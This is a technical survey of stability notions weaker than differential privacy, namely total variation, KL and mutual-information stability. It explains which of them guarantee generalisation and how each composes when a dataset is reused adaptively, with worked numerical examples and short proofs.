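# Stability notions weaker than differential privacy: which ones give generalisation, and which survive adaptive reuse of data

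## Data reuse and what a stability notion must deliver

Adaptive data analysis means asking several questions of one dataset, with earlier answers shaping later questions. Researchers do it when they plot their data before choosing a model, tune a classifier against the same test set for months, or follow up another group's finding in a shared database. Reusing data avoids having to collect more, which is often expensive or impossible. It also makes it easier to overfit, which means picking up patterns that hold in the sample by chance but not in the population. An analysis generalises when what it reports about the sample also holds for the population.

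One defence against overfitting is stability. An algorithm is stable, loosely, if changing a single record hardly changes its output, which limits how much the output can reflect chance features of the sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that one stability condition, differential privacy, prevents overfitting even when an analyst reuses the data many times. Computer scientists had devised differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. It is a very strict condition for statistical work, and researchers have since tried to find out how far they can relax it and still prevent overfitting.

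### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In the standard model, a dataset S contains n records drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. A statistical query is a function q that maps each record to a number in [0,1], and the analyst wants to know its population mean, q(D). Disease prevalence and classifier accuracy are both examples of such means. The average of q over the dataset is q(S), and the gap between q(S) and q(D) is the generalisation error.

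Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, set the problem up as a game between an analyst and a mechanism that holds the data. The analyst, who may be a person or a program, sends the mechanism k queries one at a time, and each query may depend on all the answers so far. The mechanism succeeds if, with high probability, all k answers lie within α of the population means. The analyst may choose queries in any way but can access the data only through the answers.

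The obvious mechanism returns q(S). For a query that the analyst fixed before seeing any data, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an error above α by 2e^(−2α²n). Summing this bound over k such queries shows that about log(k)/α² records are enough for all of them. With 2,500 queries, α = 0.05 and a 5% chance of any failure, the full bound gives about 2,300 records.

The inequality applies to each query separately and requires the query to be fixed before the data are drawn. An adaptive analyst chooses queries after seeing answers computed from the data. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, each with a label and 2,500 features, and every label and feature is an independent fair coin flip. For each feature, the analyst asks what fraction of records have that feature equal to the label. The true answer is always 50%, but the sample answers scatter around it with a standard deviation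 of half a percentage point. The analyst reverses the features that came out below 50% and predicts the label by a majority vote of all 2,500.

After the reversals, an average feature agrees with the label on about 50.4% of the sample. The vote adds up 2,500 such features, so on a record from the sample, correct votes outnumber wrong ones by about 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 50. The ratio of these two numbers, 0.4, equals √(2k/(πn)). A normal variable with mean 0.4 and unit variance is positive about 65% of the time, so the vote scores about 65% on the sample, compared with 50% on the population. Dwork and colleagues work through a similar example, in which the analyst fits a linear model to pure Gaussian noise and the apparent strength of the fit is also √(2k/(πn)).

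The first 2,500 answers in this example were accurate, and only the last was badly wrong. Its error was 0.15, and an error that large would have a probability below 10^(−200) for a fixed query. Had all 2,501 queries been fixed in advance, every error would have been under 0.024 with 95% probability. But the last query was one of 2^2500 possible votes, and which one depended on the sample. A bound that covers every vote the analyst might have asked about has to replace log(2,500), about 8, with log(2^2500), about 1,733, which is roughly where the exponential loss comes from. With raw averages as answers, k adaptive queries at error α need at least on the order of k/α² records, or a million for 2,500 queries at α = 0.05, ignoring constants.

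Splitting the data into k parts and using a new part for each query restores the classical guarantee but requires more data. Smith (2017) notes in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* that each query then gets only n/k records, and the total needed is about k·log(k)/α². In the example above, a single split would have been enough, with half the records held back for the final vote, because the analyst adapted only once. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) observes that the best method depends largely on the number of rounds of adaptation. A general-purpose mechanism has to work even when there are many.

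Evidence on how often this happens in practice is mixed. Dwork and colleagues cite Kaggle machine learning competitions, where scores on the reused test set frequently turned out too high. A later, more systematic comparison, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting. Deliberate attacks can also be weaker than the binary example suggests. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) attacked the ImageNet test set, which has 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, and their best method overfitted by about 3% with 5,000 queries. The bounds here are worst-case guarantees, so they matter most to someone who needs to rule out overfitting without knowing how the analyst behaved.

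### Measuring how much an output depends on the data

Stability here means that two output distributions are close, and the notions differ in what "close" means. For example, an algorithm that randomly prints yes or no might print yes with probability 0.6 on dataset S and 0.5 on a neighbouring dataset S′ (one of the same size that differs in one record).

**Total variation (TV) distance** is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. Here it is 0.1.

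**KL divergence** is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution. Here it is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.0201 nats. It isn't symmetric, and in the other direction it is about 0.0204 nats. It is infinite when an output has positive probability under the first distribution but zero probability under the second.

**Differential privacy** with parameters ε and δ requires, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set O of outputs,

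Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

In the example, the largest ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, for the output "no". Pure differential privacy (δ = 0) therefore requires ε ≥ ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22 for this pair. An ε of 0.1 also works if δ is at least about 0.058.

**Mutual information** needs a random input. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of input and output and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when they are independent. Suppose the input is a single record, a fair coin flip, and the algorithm prints the record's value with probability 0.6 and the opposite value otherwise. The mutual information is then the same 0.0201 nats, or 0.029 bits, because each value of the record shifts the output distribution from (0.5, 0.5) to either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6).

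Pinsker's inequality bounds TV distance above by √(KL/2), which in the example gives 0.1003, close to the true value of 0.1. The data-processing inequality says that no further computation on the output can increase TV distance, KL divergence or mutual information. For instance, flipping the printed answer with probability 0.1 reduces the TV distance from 0.1 to 0.08.

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over successive outputs (Y₁, Y₂) is the divergence for Y₁ plus the expected divergence for Y₂ given Y₁. For mutual information, the rule is I(S; Y₁, Y₂) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁). For 25 independent runs of the yes/no algorithm, the KL divergence is therefore 25 × 0.0201 ≈ 0.50, and Pinsker's inequality limits the TV distance to about 0.5. Adding up 25 TV distances of 0.1 instead gives a bound of 2.5, which is useless because TV distance never exceeds 1.

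### How privacy yields generalisation

Dwork and colleagues start by treating the analyst and the mechanism as one algorithm that takes in S and outputs a query. The analyst sees only the mechanism's answers, and differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, which is any further computation on an output that does not use the data again. So if the mechanism is private, the combined algorithm is private too, whatever the analyst's strategy. It remains to show that a private algorithm rarely outputs a query with a large generalisation error.

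Bassily and colleagues give a short proof that this holds on average. Take one record x in S and replace it with a fresh draw x′ from D. Privacy limits how much this changes the distribution of the output query, and hence the distribution of the query's value at x. But after the replacement x is no longer in the dataset, and it stands to the new dataset exactly as any fresh draw from D stands to the old one. The query's average value at its own records is therefore at most e^ε times its average value at fresh records, plus δ. Since queries lie in [0,1], averaging over all n records gives

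|E[q(S)] − E[q(D)]| ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ.

With ε = 0.05 and negligible δ, the right side is about 0.051. Positive and negative errors can cancel in this average, and the bound does not directly control rare, large errors. Dwork and colleagues describe the statement as folklore among experts, and their own advance was a version that holds with high probability.

For pure differential privacy, the proof swaps several records at once. Replacing p records changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(pε), so the p-th moment of q(S) is at most e^(pε) times what it would be on a fresh dataset, and bounding the high moments bounds the tail. By the resulting theorem, if ε ≤ α/2 and n ≥ 12·ln(4/β)/α², the error exceeds α with probability at most β. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, a later overview by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, gives the tail bound as 6e^(−ε²n) for an error above ε. Apart from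 constants, a query chosen by a private algorithm has the same tail bound as one fixed in advance.

The case δ > 0 matters because the better noise mechanisms need it. The first proof for this case required δ = exp(−4·ln(8/β)/α), which is about 10^(−88) at α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. Bassily and colleagues relaxed the requirement to αβ/32, or about 0.00016 for the same α and β, although with a smaller ε of α/64. Their proof uses a thought experiment in which about 1/β copies of the whole interaction each run on an independent dataset, and a monitor that knows D picks the worst query from all of them. Changing one record affects only one copy, so the monitor is as private as the original mechanism. If each interaction went wrong with probability above β, the monitor would find a bad query with constant probability, and its average error would be large. The swapping argument, extended to many datasets,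 rules this out provided the answers are also accurate on the sample. In the extended argument, the e^ε − 1 term is unchanged and only the δ term grows with the number of copies.

### Why noise reduces the cost to √k

A simple private mechanism for statistical queries computes q(S) and adds random noise. Changing one record changes an average over n records by at most 1/n. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ masks that change with a privacy loss of about 1/(nσ) per answer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

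These costs grow slowly. In the worst case k answers, each ε-private, might cost kε together, but the privacy losses partly cancel, and Dwork and colleagues quote a bound in which the total ε is

ε√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

at the price of a slightly larger δ. With ε = 0.01, k = 2,500 and δ′ = 10^(−6) this is about 2.9, where plain addition gives 25. So k noisy answers cost about √k/(nσ), and overfitting is of that order too. The noise itself adds an error of about σ. Smith and Ullman (2025), in *Adaptive Data Analysis*, write the total as √k/(nσ) + σ. It is smallest at σ = k^(1/4)/√n, where both terms are equal, and asking for a total of α gives n of about √k/α². In their example, with 1,000 records and 100 queries, some noise cuts the overestimate of the final score from about 0.10 to about 0.06.

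The first analysis, by Dwork and colleagues, needed √k/α^2.5 records up to logarithmic factors. Bassily and colleagues reduced this to √k/α². For 2,500 queries at α = 0.05, the improved rate is 20,000 records, compared with a million for raw averages, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

In the majority-vote attack, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is four times the typical deviation of a feature, so the analyst gets many of the signs wrong, and the vote's accuracy on the sample drops from 65% to about 54%. The analyst can reduce the noise by repeating questions and averaging the answers, but lowering its standard deviation to 0.005 takes 16 repetitions of each question, or 40,000 questions in total. Some randomness is unavoidable against an analyst with unlimited computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*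 that such an analyst can make any deterministic mechanism fail after roughly n queries, while randomised ones can answer about n².

### What makes privacy strict

The definition contains two "for all" clauses, and each makes it harder to satisfy. One covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that D would practically never produce. For example, changing one of 10,001 evenly spread numbers between 0 and 1 barely moves their median. But if 5,001 of the numbers are 0 and 5,000 are 1, changing one 0 to a 1 moves the median from 0 to 1. Noise of a fixed size large enough to hide this jump would also obscure the median on all the ordinary datasets.

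The definition must also hold for every set of outputs, up to an additive slack of δ. An output that appears with probability 0.001 on S and never on S′ violates pure differential privacy (δ = 0), however large ε is. But it adds only 0.001 to the TV distance and hardly affects average generalisation error.

This strictness makes some problems impossible to solve. Smith gives the example of learning a threshold, a cut-off point on the real line that separates two classes, which no differentially private algorithm can do. Other algorithms can, and they still satisfy post hoc generalisation, which means that nobody who sees only the output can find a statistical query with a large generalisation error. A notion weaker than differential privacy could therefore allow more algorithms and still guarantee generalisation. TV stability and KL stability were early attempts at such a notion. They still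 apply to all neighbouring datasets, but replace the multiplicative comparison with a bound on TV distance or KL divergence.

### Three tests for a weaker notion

**Does it imply generalisation, and how reliably?** A bound on the average error is much weaker than a bound that holds with high probability. Consider an algorithm that publishes the whole dataset with probability 0.01 and otherwise prints nothing. The average error is at most about 0.01, yet one time in a hundred the analyst can construct a query whose answer on the dataset is almost completely wrong. By Markov's inequality, if the average absolute error is η, the error exceeds α with probability at most η/α. Suppose an analyst wants 2,500 answers all to be accurate to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If the allowed failure probability is split equally among them, each answer can fail with probability at most 0.00002, and Markov's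 inequality then requires an average error of at most one in a million. A bound with an exponential tail depends on the failure probability only through the logarithm of 1/0.00002, which is about 11.

A stability notion must survive post-processing, because otherwise one can't merge analyst and mechanism into a single algorithm, which is the first step of the proof above. Older notions of stability in learning theory mostly measured how much the error of a learned predictor changes when one record changes, and Dwork and colleagues point out that these notions are not robust to post-processing. For example, changing one record moves a raw average by at most 1/n, but Smith observes that an analyst can design a first query so that the low-order digits of its exact average encode every record in the dataset. The second query then takes the value 1 on exactly those records and 0 elsewhere, so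 its sample average is 1, while its population mean is close to 0 if D is spread over many possible records. Notions that compare output distributions avoid this problem because of the data-processing inequality.

**Does it compose adaptively?** Suppose one algorithm reads the dataset S and outputs y₁, and a second reads S and y₁ and outputs y₂. A notion composes adaptively if the guarantees of the two algorithms imply a guarantee for the pair (y₁, y₂). Fixing y₁ turns the second algorithm into an ordinary one that maps datasets to outputs, and it must meet its guarantee for every fixed y₁, not just on average over the first algorithm's outputs. The average is not enough because the first algorithm could ignore the data and print a random string, and the second could print the dataset encrypted with that string as the key. Averaged over keys, the second output is pure noise and reveals nothing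 about the data, but anyone who holds both outputs can read every record.

Pure differential privacy passes this test by a short argument. The probability of (y₁, y₂) is the probability of y₁ times that of y₂ given y₁. Changing one record changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^(ε₁) and, because y₁ is fixed, the second by a factor of at most e^(ε₂). These bounds hold however the data arose, because the definition covers all neighbouring datasets. A weaker notion may constrain an algorithm only when the records are independent draws from D, and the argument then fails. Conditional on y₁, the records are in general no longer independent, even if the first algorithm was harmless by itself, so the second algorithm runs on data that its guarantee doesn't cover.

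## Total variation and KL stability between neighbouring datasets, 2015

In Bassily and colleagues' definitions, an algorithm A is TV stable with parameter τ if the TV distance between A(S) and A(S′) is at most τ for all neighbouring S and S′. It is KL stable with parameter κ if the KL divergence between A(S) and A(S′) is at most κ for all such pairs, in both directions. Post-processing preserves both properties, by the data-processing inequality.

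The paper writes κ as 2ε². By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so KL stability with κ = 2ε² implies TV stability with τ = ε. Pure differential privacy (δ = 0) is stronger than either. It keeps every probability ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the KL divergence is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is below 2ε² when ε ≤ 1.

KL stability does not imply ε-differential privacy. An average with Gaussian noise is KL stable, but the ratio between two shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit in the tails, so no finite ε bounds it. TV stability does not imply KL stability either. An average with uniform noise is TV stable, but the KL divergence between its output distributions on S and S′ is infinite, because some outputs are possible on S and impossible on S′.

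Differential privacy with δ > 0 doesn't fit neatly into this order. For ε ≤ 1 it implies TV stability with τ = 2ε + δ, but it doesn't imply KL stability for any κ, because a single output with probability 10^(−10) on S and zero on S′ makes the KL divergence infinite. The condition for τ-TV stability is the same as that for (0, τ)-differential privacy, since setting ε = 0 in the definition of differential privacy leaves only the additive slack.

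Both relaxations still require the bound to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Feldman and Steinke (2017) later relaxed this requirement too, by averaging the KL divergence over records in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*.

### TV stability bounds the average error

Suppose A reads S and outputs a statistical query q. The swapping argument for differential privacy still works, but the change is additive instead of multiplicative. Swapping a record x_i for a fresh draw before A runs changes the expected value of q(x_i) by at most τ, because q(x_i) lies between 0 and 1.

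After the swap, x_i is independent of the dataset, so that expected value is E[q(D)]. Averaging over the n records gives

|E[q(S)] − E[q(D)]| ≤ τ.

The constant can't be improved. Let A publish the whole dataset with probability τ and otherwise publish nothing, and let the query equal 1 on the published records and 0 elsewhere. If D is continuous, the error is 1 whenever A publishes and 0 otherwise, so the average error is exactly τ.

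Bassily and colleagues state a more general lemma with a larger constant. It covers low-sensitivity queries, which are functions of the whole dataset that change by at most Δ when one record changes. One example is the error rate of the best decision tree of a given size. The bound is 2τΔn, or 2τ for a statistical query, where Δ = 1/n. The factor of 2 appears in both the 2015 preprint and the 2021 journal version.

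It comes from one step of the proof, which measures how much a record contributes to a query by comparing the query's value before and after replacing that record with a fixed element. The difference lies between −Δ and Δ, a range of 2Δ. If the comparison is instead with the smallest value the query could take as that record varies, the difference lies between 0 and Δ. The rest of the proof still holds, and the bound becomes τΔn.

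So far the bound covers the average signed error of one query. An analyst who asks k queries cares about the largest error among the answers, so Bassily and colleagues use a monitor that takes a single interaction and outputs the query whose answer is furthest from the population mean. If that answer was too low, the monitor outputs 1 − q instead of q, so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

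The monitor uses the transcript and D but not S, so it is post-processing. If the whole interaction is τ-TV stable, so is the monitor, and the reported query's sample average exceeds its population mean by at most τ on average. Noise may also make the answer differ from the sample average. So the expected largest error over all k answers is at most τ plus the expected largest gap between an answer and its sample average. This bound depends on k only through the noise and through τ, which grows with k.

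### Composition over many rounds

Bassily and colleagues state the composition rules for both notions without proof, but the proofs are short. Both proofs require the mechanism to meet its guarantee in every round for every fixed history of earlier answers.

For TV distance, the proof uses a coupling, which is a way of sampling from two distributions together. If two distributions are within TV distance τ, one can draw a pair of samples, one from each, that agree with probability at least 1 − τ. Run the first round on S and on S′ in this way. If the two outputs agree, the analyst sees the same history in both runs and asks the same next question, so one can couple the second round in the same way. The two runs agree through all k rounds with probability at least (1 − τ)^k. The TV distance between the transcripts is therefore at most

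1 − (1 − τ)^k ≤ kτ.

For KL divergence, the chain rule does the work. The divergence between the transcripts is the sum, over rounds, of the expected divergence in that round given the history. Each of these is at most κ, so the total is at most kκ. Applying Pinsker's inequality once, at the end, bounds the TV distance between the transcripts by

√(kκ/2) = √k · √(κ/2).

The TV bound is √(κ/2) for a single round and grows by a factor of √k over k rounds, provided the analyst adds the KL bounds before applying Pinsker's inequality. Applying the inequality after every round and adding the resulting TV bounds gives a factor of k instead.

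### Gaussian noise by both methods

When a mechanism adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to q(S), its output distributions on neighbouring datasets are Gaussians with the same variance and means at most 1/n apart. The KL divergence between them is at most 1/(2n²σ²), so by Pinsker's inequality the TV distance is at most 1/(2nσ). *Lecture 12* (Sorrell, 2025), from a course on replicable machine learning, gives the slightly better direct bound 1/(√(2π)nσ), or about 0.40/(nσ).

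Suppose there are 10,000 queries, and allow 0.05 for the noise (σ = 0.05) and another 0.05 for overfitting. Adding TV distances of 1/(2nσ) gives a total of k/(2nσ). Keeping this below α = 0.05 takes

n = k/(2α²) = 10,000/0.005 = 2,000,000 records.

Adding KL divergences gives a total TV distance of at most √k/(2nσ), and

n = √k/(2α²) = 100/0.005 = 20,000 records.

Sorrell's constant would lower the first figure to about 1,600,000. Both figures assume the noise is always one standard deviation, but the largest of 10,000 Gaussian draws is typically about four standard deviations. Keeping that draw within 0.05 requires cutting σ to 0.0125, which multiplies both figures by four. Their ratio stays at √k, or 100.

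Both calculations are for the same mechanism, with the same noise, and differ only in how they bound its stability. For a fixed list of queries, one can also compute the exact TV distance. Suppose n = 20,000, σ = 0.05, and changing one record shifts all k = 10,000 answers by the full 1/n. The two output distributions are then Gaussians in k dimensions whose centres are √k/n apart, and their TV distance is about 0.04. The KL method bounds it by 0.05. Adding the TV distances for the individual queries, even with Sorrell's constant, gives a bound of 4, which is useless because TV distance cannot exceed 1.

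The figure of 2,000,000 is also of order k/α², the same rate as for averages without noise. Someone who could only add TV distances would conclude that noise doesn't reduce the amount of data needed for adaptive queries.

### Why TV distances have to add

The √k rate does not hold for every TV-stable algorithm. An algorithm that publishes its whole dataset with probability 0.01 is 0.01-TV stable. Its KL divergence is infinite, because it outputs S with probability 0.01 when run on S and never when run on a neighbour of S. After 100 independent runs, it has published the data at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This equals the upper bound of 1 − (1 − τ)^k from the coupling argument, so TV distance can't accumulate any faster. For small kτ the growth is almost linear, so ten runs publish the data at least once with probability 9.6%, close to ten times the probability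 for one run.

An algorithm that prints yes with probability 0.505 on S and 0.495 on S′ has the same single-run TV distance as the publishing algorithm, 0.01, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0002. Over 100 runs, the KL method bounds the TV distance by 0.1, and the true value is about 0.08. The publishing algorithm's distance comes from one rare output that reveals everything, and the chances of such an event add up over runs. In the yes/no algorithm, a small shift in common outputs produces the distance. Each run gives weak evidence that often points the wrong way, so most of it cancels. An analyst therefore can't predict from the single-run TV distance alone which kind of growth to expect.

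The difference can also arise between two ordinary noise mechanisms. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation as the Gaussian noise in the earlier example, 0.05, has a width of about 0.173. With n = 20,000 records, the TV distance for one answer is then 1/(0.173n), or about 0.00029, a little less than the 0.00040 for Gaussian noise. But each answer has that same small chance of falling where it would be impossible on the neighbouring dataset. If one record shifts all 10,000 answers, the TV distance for all of them together is about 0.94, compared with 0.04 for Gaussian noise.

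### From average accuracy to high probability

An average error of 0.05 does not show how often an answer is badly wrong. Under differential privacy, proofs bound this frequency using the monitor, which takes many copies of the interaction and reports the worst query and the number of the copy it came from. If each of T = 1/β copies contained an error above α with probability more than β, the reported error would average more than 0.63α. The argument therefore works only if stability keeps the average below that level.

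To see what stability allows, we split the expected sample average of the reported query into T terms, one for each copy. The term for copy m counts the query's average on dataset S_m if the monitor reports copy m, and zero otherwise. We then replace one record of S_m with a fresh draw, as in the proof for a single dataset.

Under differential privacy, the swap changes a term by a factor of at most e^ε, plus at most δ. The monitor reports only one copy, so the T terms together add up to at most 1, and the factor e^ε adds at most e^ε − 1 to the whole sum. Only the δ's accumulate. Under TV stability, the swap can add τ to every term, even though a typical term is only about 1/T in size. The resulting bounds on the average error of the reported query are

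- e^ε − 1 + Tδ under differential privacy,
- Tτ under TV stability.

With 100 copies, the first bound is about 0.0102 when ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^(−6). The second is 1 when τ = 0.01, which makes it trivial.

A smaller failure probability β requires more copies and a proportionally smaller δ in the first case or τ in the second. The Gaussian noise that differential privacy requires grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the square root of log(1/δ), so cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the noise by about 60%. Cutting τ by the same factor takes 100 times as much noise, or 100 times as many records. Once τ is as small as αβ, Markov's inequality gives the result without the extra copies.

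Nissim and Stemmer (2015), in *On the Generalization Properties of Differential Privacy*, used many copies to prove a high-probability bound for every differentially private algorithm that outputs a query, whether or not it gives accurate answers. If n is at least (2/ε²)·ln(8/δ), the query's generalisation error exceeds 13ε with probability at most (2δ/ε)·ln(2/ε). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^(−10), the bound requires about 500,000 records and limits the probability of an error above 0.13 to about 10^(−7). The earlier bound by Dwork and colleagues, 8δ^ε, is above 1 for the same parameters.

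Nissim and Stemmer also showed that the failure probability can be larger than δ by a factor of about 1/ε. Their example is an algorithm with ε = 0, so it is TV-stable with τ = δ. It divides the dataset into 1/α blocks and publishes each block independently with probability δ. Changing one record affects only one block, so the TV distance is at most δ. If it publishes any block, the query that equals 1 on the published records has an error of at least α.

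With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.001 there are 20 blocks, and the chance that at least one is published is just under 2%. The average error is 0.001, so Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 2%. Markov's inequality is therefore close to the best possible general bound for TV stability. An algorithm that published everything at once with probability 0.001 would have the same average error, but it would fail about 20 times less often and far more severely.

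KL stability also permits rare, large failures, as long as the output is noisy enough to keep the divergence finite. Suppose that the records come uniformly from a million possible values. With probability 0.01, an algorithm publishes a copy of its 10,000-record dataset in which it keeps each record with probability 1/2 and otherwise substitutes a random value. The rest of the time it publishes nothing. Its KL divergence between neighbouring datasets is at most 0.01 × ½·ln(1,000,001), or about 0.069. Yet when it publishes, the query that equals 1 on the published values and 0 elsewhere averages about 0.5 on the sample and at most 0.01 on the population.

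The probability of this failure falls only in proportion to κ. Bassily and colleagues describe the tails under TV and KL stability as polynomial, compared with exponential tails under differential privacy. KL stability also bounds the mutual information between dataset and output, but the same example limits how well that bound can control rare failures. Some KL-stable mechanisms can do much better than the general guarantee. Adding Gaussian noise, for instance, also satisfies differential privacy with a tiny δ, so the high-probability bound for differential privacy applies to it too.

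TV stability does give a high-probability statement of a more limited kind. Sorrell (2025), in *Lecture 13*, bounds the error after averaging over the algorithm's own randomness. Except with probability p over the choice of sample, this averaged error is at most

τ + (2τn + 1)·√(ln(2/p)/n).

The proof outlined in *Lecture 14* (Sorrell, 2025) first bounds the mean of the averaged error over samples by τ, then shows that changing one record moves the averaged error by at most 2τ + 1/n. It then applies McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound for functions that depend only slightly on each record. The result is useful only when τ is well below 1/√n. With 20,000 records, τ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the bound is about 33. Averaging over the algorithm's randomness also hides rare, large failures, such as publishing the dataset in one run out of a hundred.

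Changing the mechanism can turn average accuracy into high-probability accuracy, but this requires more data. An earlier manuscript, *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Smith and colleagues, 2015), describes a mechanism that splits the data into subsamples and answers queries from one subsample at a time. A separate algorithm, the censor, checks each answer against its own sample. If an answer looks wrong, the mechanism discards its subsample, restarts on a fresh one and answers the query again.

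If the average largest error is at most α/4, Markov's inequality implies that each subsample answers all k queries with errors below α/2 at least half the time. The chance that every subsample so far has failed therefore at least halves with each new one, and ⌈log₂(4/β)⌉ subsamples are enough, which is 9 for a failure probability of 1% and 22 for one in a million. The censor also reuses its data, but it reveals very little because it only passes or rejects answers and stops after a small number c of rejections. There are at most about (k + 1)^c possible sequences of passes and rejections, few enough to cover with a union bound. Even so, for 10,000 queries, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the formula in the manuscript requires about 310,000 records for the censor alone.

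Bassily, Smith and colleagues designed this for differentially private mechanisms, but the amplification step needs only average accuracy, so it works equally well for TV-stable or KL-stable mechanisms. The high-probability guarantee applies to the mechanism and censor together, and covers only the answers they release. It does not protect against a bad query that someone later constructs from the output of a TV-stable algorithm run without a censor.

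## Mutual information between data and output, 2015–2019

TV stability and KL stability compare outputs on every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that almost never occur. For a dataset S drawn from D and an output Y, the mutual information I(S; Y) instead measures how strongly the output depends on the data, averaged over the datasets that D produces. The algorithm's behaviour on other datasets does not affect I(S; Y).

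Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used mutual information to study selective reporting. In their model, an analyst looks at the data and then chooses which of m statistics to report; T is the number of the chosen statistic. In one example, the analyst has weights and gene-expression data for 1,000 people and reports whichever of 2,000 genes correlates most strongly with weight change. That correlation will usually shrink in a replication, even though each estimate is unbiased by itself. Russo and Zou bound the average bias in terms of the mutual information between T and the values of the m statistics, whatever method the analyst uses to choose.

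*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) instead uses I(S; Y), which also covers algorithms with infinitely many possible outputs. By the data-processing inequality, I(S; Y) is never smaller than Russo and Zou's quantity, and it can be much larger. Suppose an analyst measures many normally distributed biomarkers and reports the mean of the one with the largest sample variance. The choice depends heavily on the data, but the sample variance of normal data is independent of the sample mean, so Russo and Zou's quantity and the bias are both zero. However, I(S; Y) is often easier to calculate, and a bound on it covers any query that someone later derives from Y.

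### Deriving the bound

Suppose the output is a statistical query q, chosen after the algorithm has read S. The proof compares this situation with one in which q is independent of S and the expected generalisation error is zero. It starts from the variational formula for KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q and any function F for which the averages exist,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − ln E_Q[e^F],

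with equality for the best choice of F. The inequality is a case of Jensen's: E_Q[e^F] is at least the average of e^(F − ln(P/Q)) under P, and the logarithm of that average is at least E_P[F] − KL(P‖Q).

Let P be the joint distribution of S and q, and let Q be their distribution when q comes from a run on a separate dataset, so that q is independent of S. Then KL(P‖Q) = I(S; q) by definition. Let F = λ(q(S) − q(D)) for any real number λ. The average of F under P is λΔ, where Δ is the expected generalisation error.

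Hoeffding's lemma handles the other term. It states that a random variable X in [0,1] with mean μ satisfies E[e^(t(X−μ))] ≤ e^(t²/8). Under Q, q(S) is an average of n independent values in [0,1], so the lemma applies n times with t = λ/n and gives E_Q[e^F] ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)). Substituting both terms gives

I(S; q) ≥ λΔ − λ²/(8n).

The right side is largest at λ = 4nΔ, where it equals 2nΔ². Therefore

|E[q(S)] − E[q(D)]| ≤ √(I(S; q)/(2n)).

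Subtracting q(D) inside F is necessary. Xu and Raginsky's proof uses q(S) alone and treats it as concentrated to within about 1/√n under Q. This fails if, for example, an algorithm outputs the constant query 0 or the constant query 1 with equal probability, because q(S) is then 0 or 1 however large n is. The theorem is still correct, because subtracting q(D) repairs this step.

Positive and negative errors can cancel in Δ. Xu and Raginsky bound the average absolute error by including the sign of the error in the output. This adds at most ln 2 nats to I, so the bound becomes √((I + ln 2)/(2n)).

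### Choosing one query out of 1,000

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 records and a fixed list of 1,000 queries, and reports the query with the highest sample average. The output has 1,000 possible values, so its mutual information with the data, I, is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The expected error is then at most √(6.9/20,000), or 0.019. The average absolute error is at most 0.0195. Russo and Zou's earlier inequality for absolute error, with a constant of 36, would give a bound of 0.67.

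The bound of 0.019 is close to the true expected error if the queries behave like independent fair coin flips. Each sample average then has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the largest of 1,000 such averages exceeds 0.5 by about 0.016 on average. If the analyst instead picks at random from the 100 highest averages, the mutual information I falls to ln(1,000/100), or 2.3 nats, which lowers the bound to 0.011. The true expected error falls to about 0.009.

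Differences between the queries' population means also reduce the information. If one query has a higher mean than the others and the analyst selects it 99% of the time, the entropy of the choice is at most 0.125 nats, and the bound on the bias drops to 0.0025. Russo and Zou simulated this effect with 1,000 statistics, one of which had a true mean above zero, and found that the bias and the bound both fell as that mean rose. Worst-case stability notions do not reflect this effect, because they apply equally to datasets with no signal.

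The bound can be loose. An analyst might use the value of one of m statistics to decide which of the others to report. If that statistic is independent of the others, the choice can carry ln(m − 1) nats of information about the data without causing bias.

### Where bounds on the information come from

Calculating I(S; Y) exactly requires knowing D, so a usable bound has to hold for every D. The simplest bound is the entropy of the output, which is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. An output of b bits therefore contains at most b·ln 2 nats of information about S, however the algorithm computes it.

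KL stability gives a second bound, one record at a time. By the chain rule, I(S; Y) is a sum of n terms, where term i is the information that Y gives about record i once the earlier records are known. Because the records are independent, conditioning on the later records as well can only increase each term. With all other records fixed, the term is the average KL divergence from the output distribution on S to a mixture of the output distributions over fresh draws of record i. KL divergence is convex, so this is at most the average divergence between two neighbouring datasets. If κ bounds that divergence for every pair, then

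I(S; Y) ≤ κn.

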